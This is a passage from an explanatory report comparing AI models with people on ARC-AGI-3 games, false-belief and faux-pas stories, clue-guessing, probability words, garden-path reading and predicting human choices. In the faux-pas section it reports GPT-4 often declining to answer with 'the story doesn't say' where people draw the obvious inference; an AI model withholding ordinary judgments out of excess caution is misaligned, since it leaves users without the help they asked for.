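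The launch scores were very low under either baseline. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports the March scores, when the baseline was still the second-best player. The April revision of the Foundation's paper describes the median baseline.

| Model | March 2026 (%) | April revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
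| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

An easier baseline can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell, so something else must also have changed. The models were barely getting past the tutorials. If each game had six levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in ten, and finished no other levels, would score about 0.5 percent.

### How the early models failed

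Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent. These scores are probably also measured against the median, since ARC Prize seems to have published them after it changed the baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of the two models, along with their written reasoning, and identifies three types of failure.

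The most common failure was "true local effect, false world model", in which a model identified what a key did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two into a plan for reproducing the pattern, and scored 0.

ARC Prize called the second type "wrong level of abstraction from training data". The models mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

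In the third type, "solved the level, didn't learn the game", a model finished a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and got no further. It scored 2.04 percent for the seven-level game, which implies a baseline of about 28 actions for the level it finished.

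The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle early on a wrong theory and stick to it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but less likely to act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize had AI coding assistants compare each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run because the official test didn't return it. More than half of the human attempts at the public games also ended unfinished, but the analysis covered only the models, so we don't know how often people got stuck for the same reasons.

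### What the models could remember

Some of the failures came from the test's harness, the program that shows a model each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them.

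The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 screens, and people take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game. ARC Prize had said that people and AI "received identical information". The instructions were the same, but people, unlike the model, could remember their reasoning from one action to the next.

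OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The settings brought Sol fairly close to the average person's estimated 48 percent, which it had seemed far below with the official harness.

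This casts doubt on some of the earlier diagnoses. A model that can't see its previous reasoning might well reopen a question it has already settled, as GPT-5.5 did with the mirror game. Forgetting explains Opus's mistake in ka59 less well, because Opus started with a wrong theory and kept it. OpenAI didn't publish a similar comparison for GPT-5.5. Even if the two settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score too, the score would have been only 1.3 percent, so the model probably lacked more than memory.

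The harness also complicated comparisons between companies. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2 percent a few days before OpenAI's post, while Sol's official score was 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses made for the benchmark were not. He was willing to accept different settings for different companies, even though this could make scores less comparable, as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

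A harness built by a team at Duke University shows why ARC Prize was strict about harnesses. It let a model search its own history with code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that scores with such a harness partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built it.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

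When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
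|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. However, people were paid for finishing games rather than for using few actions. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted.

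The leading models tended either to fail a level or to finish it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they succeeded. An agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows a similar pattern. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, typically with 23% fewer actions than the baseline. Working out the rules seems to be harder for AI systems than playing efficiently afterwards.

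Astra's near-perfect result depended on both the harness and the model. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and Astra did gain 37 points from it. But preserving the reasoning wasn't enough without a better model, since Sol also kept its reasoning and scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games. With the official harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, eight times Sol's score.

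Extra reasoning made almost no difference to scores with the Provider Adapter, but it usually helped a lot with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work out the game again on every turn. With the Standard harness, though, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain all of the gain. With effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. The way it handles a long history may account for much of that increase. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has reported separate scores for the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

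It is also unclear what Astra's lower Standard score shows about its abilities. Under that harness, it had to write notes good enough to rely on after losing its earlier reasoning, and it invented a compact shorthand for them. One note recorded the turn number, the character's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Keeping such notes takes skill, but ARC Prize hasn't tested people under the same restriction. Following Firestone's advice to give people the machine's limits would mean asking them to play with no memory beyond their own notes. Until someone tries that, the missing 37 points are not good evidence of a capability gap.

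The Provider Adapter result is better evidence that Astra can learn these games as efficiently as people do, but it doesn't show how Astra gained this ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could raise scores by training a model on large numbers of similar games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't say whether OpenAI did this. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games, but said the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real situations.

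### Results since September

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers results through late November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard scores for three of the recent models.

| Model | Standard (%) | Score in ARC Prize's list (%) |
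|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The listed scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from the Provider Adapter, and Fable 5.2's probably does too. The top model depends on the harness, with GPT-6.2 leading when models keep their reasoning and Fable 5.2 leading when they have only their notes.

Systems built specially for the benchmark have also improved. NVIDIA (2026) put Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system and reported 100 percent, compared with the model's official 30 percent. But NVIDIA used the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores. A program that replays people's moves also gets 100 percent on those. The 2026 ARC Prize competition used private games, and Faisal gives the winning score as 72.6 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes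 another entry, which used an openly available model and scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. It saved confirmed rules and rejected ideas to files it could reread later, so it had a memory that didn't depend on the model's private reasoning.

The gap has not closed for every model. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.8 percent. ARC Prize doesn't list which harness these models used, so part of the shortfall may again be due to memory.

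## Understanding stories and conversation

Stories and conversations depend on words and other people, which the ARC games leave out. Readers and listeners have to work out much of the meaning, such as what a character knows or what a speaker is hinting at. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. Many of their tests for it are short stories, so researchers can give them to language models too.

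### Where David will look for the wine

David puts some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back, he thinks the wine is still in the garage. To understand this, a reader has to separate what David believes from what is true. Psychologists call a test of this ability a false-belief task, and the Sally-Anne test is a famous example. In a control version of the story, David sees Marta move the wine, so he knows it is in the fridge.

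Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this story and 11 others. Each had 16 versions, which varied whether the character saw the move, how the last sentence began and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. The human answers came from an earlier study in which 613 people each completed the last sentence of one passage, such as "David thinks the wine is in the". For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

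log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value means that the model gives "garage" a higher probability, which is right if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

The 41 models, whose weights anyone can download, come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Most families included both base models and post-trained versions. People were right about 82.7 percent of the time. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent, and the average across models was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. Only 14 of the 41 reliably changed their log odds depending on whether the character had seen the move.

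Scores generally rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. But when the researchers tested seven more models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, the best scored 73.4 percent. Asking post-trained models a direct question, instead of having them complete a sentence, raised their average score from 59.4 to 62 percent but didn't help the best ones.

Trott and colleagues also wanted to know where people's ability to reason about other minds comes from. One theory is that people learn it partly through language. If patterns in text were enough to explain people's answers, a model's log odds should predict those answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. For all 41 models, knowing this improved the prediction a lot. People may therefore rely on something besides language statistics, though a better language model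 might still fully account for their answers.

Like people, the models were more likely to answer "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Saying that someone thinks something can hint that it isn't true, and a model could plausibly learn this from text. The size of the effect in people was in the middle of the models' range.

We can't tell from these scores how well the leading models do, because Trott and colleagues left out closed models, whose developers disclose too little about the training. They think such models might well score higher. Older systems had already mastered an easier form of the task. For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 2023 where a character would look for a moved object. All three were almost always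 right, even on newly written stories, and so were people. The two studies used different stories and ways of answering, and these differences changed the scores by more than the 8 points between people and the best open model.

Other researchers had found that small changes to such stories, like making the containers transparent, caused models to fail. These researchers assumed that people would still answer correctly, but when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, they failed on half of the alterations.

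### Missing a social blunder

Strachan and colleagues also used stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Readers then answer four questions. The first two ask whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was. The third checks that the reader followed the story, and the fourth asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The researchers scored the fourth question, for which the correct answer is no in every story.

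GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, though it matched or beat them on every other test in the study. GPT-3.5 got nearly every story wrong. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three, got nearly every story right and outscored people. On these scores alone, GPT-4 seemed to lack a social ability that LLaMA2-70B had.

GPT-4 could explain why Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains, it usually answered, wrongly, that the story didn't make this clear. Only 2 of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know. The researchers considered three explanations: the models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might think of several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might identify the most likely possibility but avoid committing to it without proof.

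The first check was to ask whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't make the inference or rank the possibilities should still have struggled. GPT-4 got every story right. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it missed the faux pas in about 9 percent of cases.

But every story in this check contained a faux pas, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would have got full marks without using the story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three versions each. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, gave no clue in another, and suggested that the speaker did know in the third. With Jill's curtains, for example, Lisa might say that she hopes Jill will replace them, that the room is bright, or that Jill should have kept the old ones.

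People and both GPT models shifted their answers in the right direction across the three versions. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often when there was a faux pas, but its answers were much the same for stories that gave no clue and stories in which the speaker knew. For every story, it also answered that someone had made an offensive remark, as the table shows.

| Who said the remark was offensive (%) | Faux pas | No clue | Speaker knew |
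|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2's top score on the original test therefore came largely from a tendency to assume ignorance and offence. GPT-4 could make the inference when asked to judge what was likely, so its low score reflected a problem of performance more than competence.

GPT-4 was still more cautious than people after the change of wording. In the stories without a clue, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. When the remark suggested that the speaker knew, GPT-4 declined in 17 of 90 answers and people never did. Strachan and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up, but they didn't test a base model, so this remains a guess. It is also debatable whether "the story doesn't say"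 should count as wrong. The answer is literally true, but most readers do draw a conclusion, and refusing to draw it would make a real conversation difficult.

### Guessing what a clue means

Someone who says "It's a bit hot in here" beside a closed window probably wants it open. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from literal words to the intended meaning. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this skill with the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a clue. The other player guesses the number. In one round the target was 70, on the cold side, and the clue was "early winter". People's guesses averaged 76.3.

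The researchers made 100 of these problems from 50 pairs of opposites. A total of 708 people wrote clues or made guesses, and the final collection has 40 guesses for the best clue to each problem. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and smaller open models. The strongest were nearly as accurate as people, and their average guesses typically correlated with people's at above 0.9.

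People's guesses varied more than the models', which the averages didn't show. Suppose half of a group guesses 65 and the other half 85, while a model always guesses 75. Both average 75, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 10. Asking the models to reason step by step generally brought their distributions closer to people's, but didn't remove the difference.

Some of this narrowness is unsurprising, since the human guesses came from 40 people and each model is a single system. It does little harm in the game, where a listener needs only one good guess, but it matters more when someone uses a model to predict how many readers will misunderstand a notice. Models' answers to moral questions are also too uniform and may leave out the minority view.

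The researchers tried to improve the models with the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. It starts with a literal listener, L₀, who hears clue u and gives each target s a probability. A speaker then prefers the clues that would lead this listener to the right target, and a more sophisticated listener, L₁, works backwards from the speaker's choice. If all targets are equally likely to begin with,

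S(u | s) = L₀(s | u) / Σ L₀(s | u′)

L₁(s | u) = S(u | s) / Σ S(u | s′)

The first sum runs over all the clues the speaker might have given, and the second over all the targets. In a made-up example, there are two targets, 70 and 95, and two clues, "early winter" and "blizzard". The literal listener gives 70 a probability of 0.6 on hearing "early winter" and 0.1 on hearing "blizzard", so the probabilities for 95 are 0.4 and 0.9. A speaker with target 70 would then choose "early winter" with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86, and a speaker with target 95 would choose it with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31. The sophisticated listener who hears "early winter" therefore gives 70 a probability of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.31), or about 0.74. This is higher than the literal listener's 0.6 because a speaker with target 95 would probably have said "blizzard".

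In the experiments, a language model served as the literal listener and also suggested the alternative clues. The calculation did little to improve the accuracy of the models' guesses, but it clearly improved their clues, even compared with step-by-step reasoning. The models seem to have been able to predict how a listener would interpret a clue, but they didn't make full use of that ability when choosing one.

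### What "likely" means

People attach different probabilities to words such as "likely" and "possible", which are common in advice. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in *npj Complexity* that compared the probabilities people and language models attach to such words. People and models agreed on extremes such as "impossible" but diverged on hedges such as "maybe". For example, Kejriwal says a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80 percent when a reader takes it to mean about 65 percent. The models' estimates also often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, and became more rigid when "he" was changed to "she".

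A test of newer models found a closer match. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the probability expressed by 11 phrases from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings with people's averages from a review of 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest.

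The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But some people take the word to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50, so the average of 37 may describe hardly anyone. A model that answers 50 agrees with the second group.

The models were also more logical than people in one respect. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the numbers given for them would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. This is another case where matching people more closely would make the models less consistent.

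To see whether each model used the words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Llama3-8B's by 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average error of only 25. So part of the problem with the small models is that the words have no stable meaning for them.

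The test used only one wording of the instructions and collected ten answers per word from each model, and the human studies are much older than the models. The test also measured only how models interpret the words, while the practical risk comes mostly from how they use them. If a model uses "unlikely" to mean a 25 percent chance of a side effect, a patient who takes the word to mean 15 percent will underestimate the risk.

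In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models use expressions of uncertainty. They collected human values for 115 of these expressions, had models include such expressions in their answers, and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were wrong. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school arithmetic problems.

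The researchers then calculated a separate value for each expression from the model's own record, choosing the values that minimised the log loss on whether each answer was right. If a model writes "possible" in 100 answers and 80 of them are right, the best value for "possible" on that evidence alone is 0.8. The full method also pulls expressions with similar meanings towards similar values, because some expressions are too rare for their values to be estimated separately.

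Models often used "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do, which fits the high number that Petridis and colleagues found. However, a number calculated this way also depends on the questions, because even a model's most doubtful answers may be right on easy arithmetic. The mismatch is weak evidence of a capability gap because it is a difference in usage that a conversion table can partly correct.

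### Where readers get stuck

Researchers can also compare AI systems with people by measuring how long people take to read each word. "The hiker found the dog" seems to be about someone finding a dog. If the sentence continues "was a delightful companion", the reader has to reinterpret it, because "found" now means "discovered that". Linguists call sentences that mislead readers in this way garden-path sentences. The US National Science Foundation article *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes a study that used them to compare human reading with the predictions of language models.

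*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests an influential theory that the more unexpected a word is, the harder it is to read. The measure of unexpectedness is surprisal, the base-2 log loss for a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can use them to calculate surprisal for any sentence.

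Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people and calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using many versions of six language model families. For each way, they measured how reading time rose with surprisal in ordinary sentences from news articles and novels. They used this relationship to predict how much longer people would spend on a garden-path sentence than on a clear version, such as one with "that" before "the dog". The table gives average results for three types of garden path. The key word is the one that exposes the misreading, like "was" in the example.

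| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the key word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in backward eye movements from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in backward eye movements from the next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time when readers went back from the key word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Extra time when readers went back from the next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

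The models predicted the short pauses of readers who kept going, but hardly any of the rereading. The last two rows cover only readings in which the reader went back, so the average delay over all readings was shorter.

Even if the models underestimated how surprising the key words were, that would not account for the full 584 ms. The highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits, or about one chance in 34 million, for the model that gave surprisal the most weight in rereading. Going from perfectly predictable to that extreme would add at most 25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms. The researchers also compared words with the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers went back, they took about 800 ms to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. No rule that converts surprisal alone into reading time can produce both results.

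Larger models trained on more text predicted even smaller effects, and so matched people less well. This may be because training on far more text than any person reads makes rare constructions more predictable to the model. Timkey and colleagues conclude that noticing and repairing a misreading takes effort of its own. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to revising an initial reading of the sentence's structure, as in "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb.

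The question isn't settled. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that a language model's surprisal can account for these effects. If so, the 409 estimates would have failed because of how those models learned to predict, not because prediction can't explain reading. A model that explains the effects would be possible, but ordinary training on text doesn't seem to produce one.

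The study didn't test what the models took garden-path sentences to mean, so it doesn't show that they misunderstand them. Its results matter when someone uses a model in place of a human reader. NSF gives the example of shelf-mounting instructions that don't make clear whether to find the wall stud before drilling. If a developer tests the instructions on another AI system that doesn't get confused where people do, the developer may miss the problem.

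### Sharing people's mistakes

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave people and 46 language models 433 questions about everyday events. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, but many people say warmer. The 142 participants in the main experiment were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2 and 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

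Details that shouldn't matter changed people's answers. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got such questions right 64 percent of the time for distant places and 58 percent for nearby objects, such as a painting. The difference was much larger when people were asked whether turning on the stove would warm food or drink that was on the table. 79 percent realised that it wouldn't warm coffee, but fewer than 1 percent realised the same about stew.

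Many models had trouble with the same questions. Google's Gemma-4-12B matched people most closely and got 61 percent right. The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and the correlation between the model's results and people's accuracy across these groups was 0.89. Within 15 of the groups, the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The match was weaker, with a correlation of 0.40, for questions that differed only in an irrelevant word, such as "stew" or "coffee".

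When a second group saw questions again, their first and second results had a correlation of 0.60, and they could give reasons for their wrong answers, so people weren't just guessing or failing to pay attention. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both match patterns here. On this view, the words "stew" and "stove" together bring cooking to mind, and the answer comes from the whole familiar scene instead of from a general model of what heats what.

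To look for this process inside the models, the researchers examined attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. In a question about a painting north of Ali, they replaced one head's activity with its activity for a different question. The other question had either a mountain in place of the painting, which shouldn't change the answer, or "south" in place of "north", which should. They found that some heads responded mainly to content and others mainly to the abstract relation.

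Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's when its content heads were switched off. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The overall pattern was the same across 15 models. Switching off content heads also reduced accuracy more, so some of the lost similarity may reflect general damage to the model.

This is fairly good evidence about how the models produce human-like answers, but only indirect evidence about people, since nobody can switch off parts of a participant's mind in the same way. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. For instance, people may have treated the question as a conversation. A speaker who mentions stew and then a stove usually means that the stew is being heated, and a cooperative listener fills in that step. The listener would be less inclined to do so for coffee, which rarely goes on a stove.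 Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, and consistent answers on a retest could reflect either a stable misunderstanding or a stable interpretation. A version stating that the stew stays on the table throughout would help to separate the two.

Whichever explanation is right, the results undermine the common argument that a model's failure after an irrelevant change of wording proves it doesn't understand the subject. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that most people don't understand stew. The argument needs evidence that people handle the same changes, and that evidence was also missing for the altered false-belief stories until someone tested people on them.

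A typical human answer also doesn't show understanding just because a person gave it. People can represent the situation correctly, and someone who says the painting is now to the south can usually see the mistake on reflection, but a quick answer may not draw on that ability. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less than Gemma-4-12B did because they avoided mistakes that people make. Using similarity to people as the measure of understanding would therefore have ranked Gemma-4-12B first, although it was the least accurate of the three.

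## Predicting choices in psychology experiments and games

A model that avoids people's mistakes might still be able to predict them. Researchers can test this by giving a model the record of a psychology experiment and measuring how well it predicts each person's next choice. Good predictions would make it possible, for example, to try out a lesson on simulated pupils or a policy on simulated citizens. But the models most people use, which have been through post-training, often predict people's choices worse than the base models they came from.

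### From a transcript to a score

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments on topics such as gambling, learning, memory, language and economic games. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response.

In one experiment, people see compound words and press E if the word exists in English or R if it doesn't. The table shows the first five words of one session. The person got four right but rejected "seaplane". The last two columns give the log loss of two made-up models. The confident model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, and the cautious model always gives it 0.85.

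| Word | Key pressed | Loss, confident model | Loss, cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| bunkpunk | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| seaplane | R | 3.91 | 1.90 |
| bloodshed | E | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| westscheme | R | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.51 |

One mistake by the person is enough to make the confident model worse than a coin toss, which would average 0.69. A good predictor also uses the person's earlier responses in the session. Someone who has just rejected a real word may be pressing R too readily, and a model can allow for that when predicting the next key.

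Binz and colleagues averaged this loss over all responses. The base model Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest average of the models they tested, 1.557. That figure isn't comparable with the ones in the table, because some experiments ask for typed words instead of a choice between two keys.

### Small losses from post-training

Binz and colleagues compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict people's behavior, using three model families that anyone can download: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They measured the difference in each experiment with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual values, and then averaged the results across experiments. Post-trained models did worse by 0.11 when trained to follow instructions, 0.14 when trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 when trained to process images.

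These effects are small, since even 0.2 counts as a small effect by convention. If the losses followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model exceeded one from the base model 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. But the base model won almost every direct comparison, and the gap appeared in every type of experiment.

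The gap has grown in newer versions of Qwen. For models trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the newest assistants aren't necessarily worse at it than the old ones. This trend comes from a single model family, and developers change many things between generations.

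Nobody has run this comparison on the leading closed models, because their developers don't release the base versions. The results for Qwen, Llama and Olmo may not apply to the closed models.

The gaps were largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in these areas because they are models of human language, and because human text contains the rough rules and biases that people reason with. Training towards correct answers may remove those biases. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't isolate which part of post-training causes the loss.

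An unfamiliar format is a less likely cause of the gap. Post-trained models normally receive messages in a chat layout, but Binz and colleagues gave them plain transcripts because these led to better predictions. The gap would have been larger with the chat layout.

### Is it only overconfidence?

Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, and log loss penalizes this heavily. For example, if people split 60/40 between two options, raising the model's probability for the majority option from 0.6 to 0.95 increases its average log loss from 0.67 to 1.23. But the model's top choice stays the same, so it still matches 60 percent of people's choices.

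Binz and colleagues used this difference to check whether post-training had only made the models more deterministic. If it had, their accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. But accuracy also fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed which option some models ranked as most likely. Overconfidence may still explain part of the gap in log loss, but not all of it.

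*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) tested how well models predicted people's choices about distorted pictures, including those from the model-vs-human experiment, after correcting each model's confidence. It compared two general-purpose models with versions trained further to choose between fixed options. The correction used a single number, called a temperature, to make each model's probabilities flatter or sharper, and Hou set it using people's answers to other pictures. After the correction, the versions with extra training predicted people's choices better in all six comparisons. Without it, one of these versions did worse than its general-purpose counterpart every time.

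The general-purpose models weren't necessarily base models, so this doesn't contradict the results from Psych-201. It shows that further training can improve predictions of human choices, and that which of two models looks more human-like can depend on how confident they are.

### Describing the participant to the model

Many researchers try to make models more human-like by telling them whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by starting each transcript with a short interview in which the participant gave details such as their age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interview made almost no difference to predictions, with effects ranging from −0.02 for a small Llama model to 0.02 for a large one.

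The result was the same in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. This may be because the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. Once the transcript includes 50 risky bets, knowing the person's age may not improve predictions much. Descriptions might help more before the first choice, when there is no other information about the person.

Earlier studies found that such descriptions can bring a model's answers closer to those of a whole population. This is easier than predicting each person's choice, because a model could learn that younger people choose an option more often without being able to tell which young person will choose it.

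### Games against the same opponent

The cost of post-training was much clearer in games where people play several rounds against the same opponent. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round.
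- **Persuasion** (3,180): a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to convince a buyer, over 20 rounds.
- **Negotiation** (1,182): a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games** (3,900): two players choose between two moves at the same time, for ten rounds.

The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They then correlated these probabilities with the decisions people made, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22.

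This count excludes pairs in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. These filters affect the size of the lead, but base models still won 380 to 100 when every pair was included.

The size of the base models' advantage also varied between games, which a count of wins doesn't show. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was large in bargaining (0.36) and negotiation (0.43), but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games. None of the models predicted individual decisions very well, and at least one of the two models reached a correlation of 0.5 in only 4 of the 480 unfiltered comparisons.

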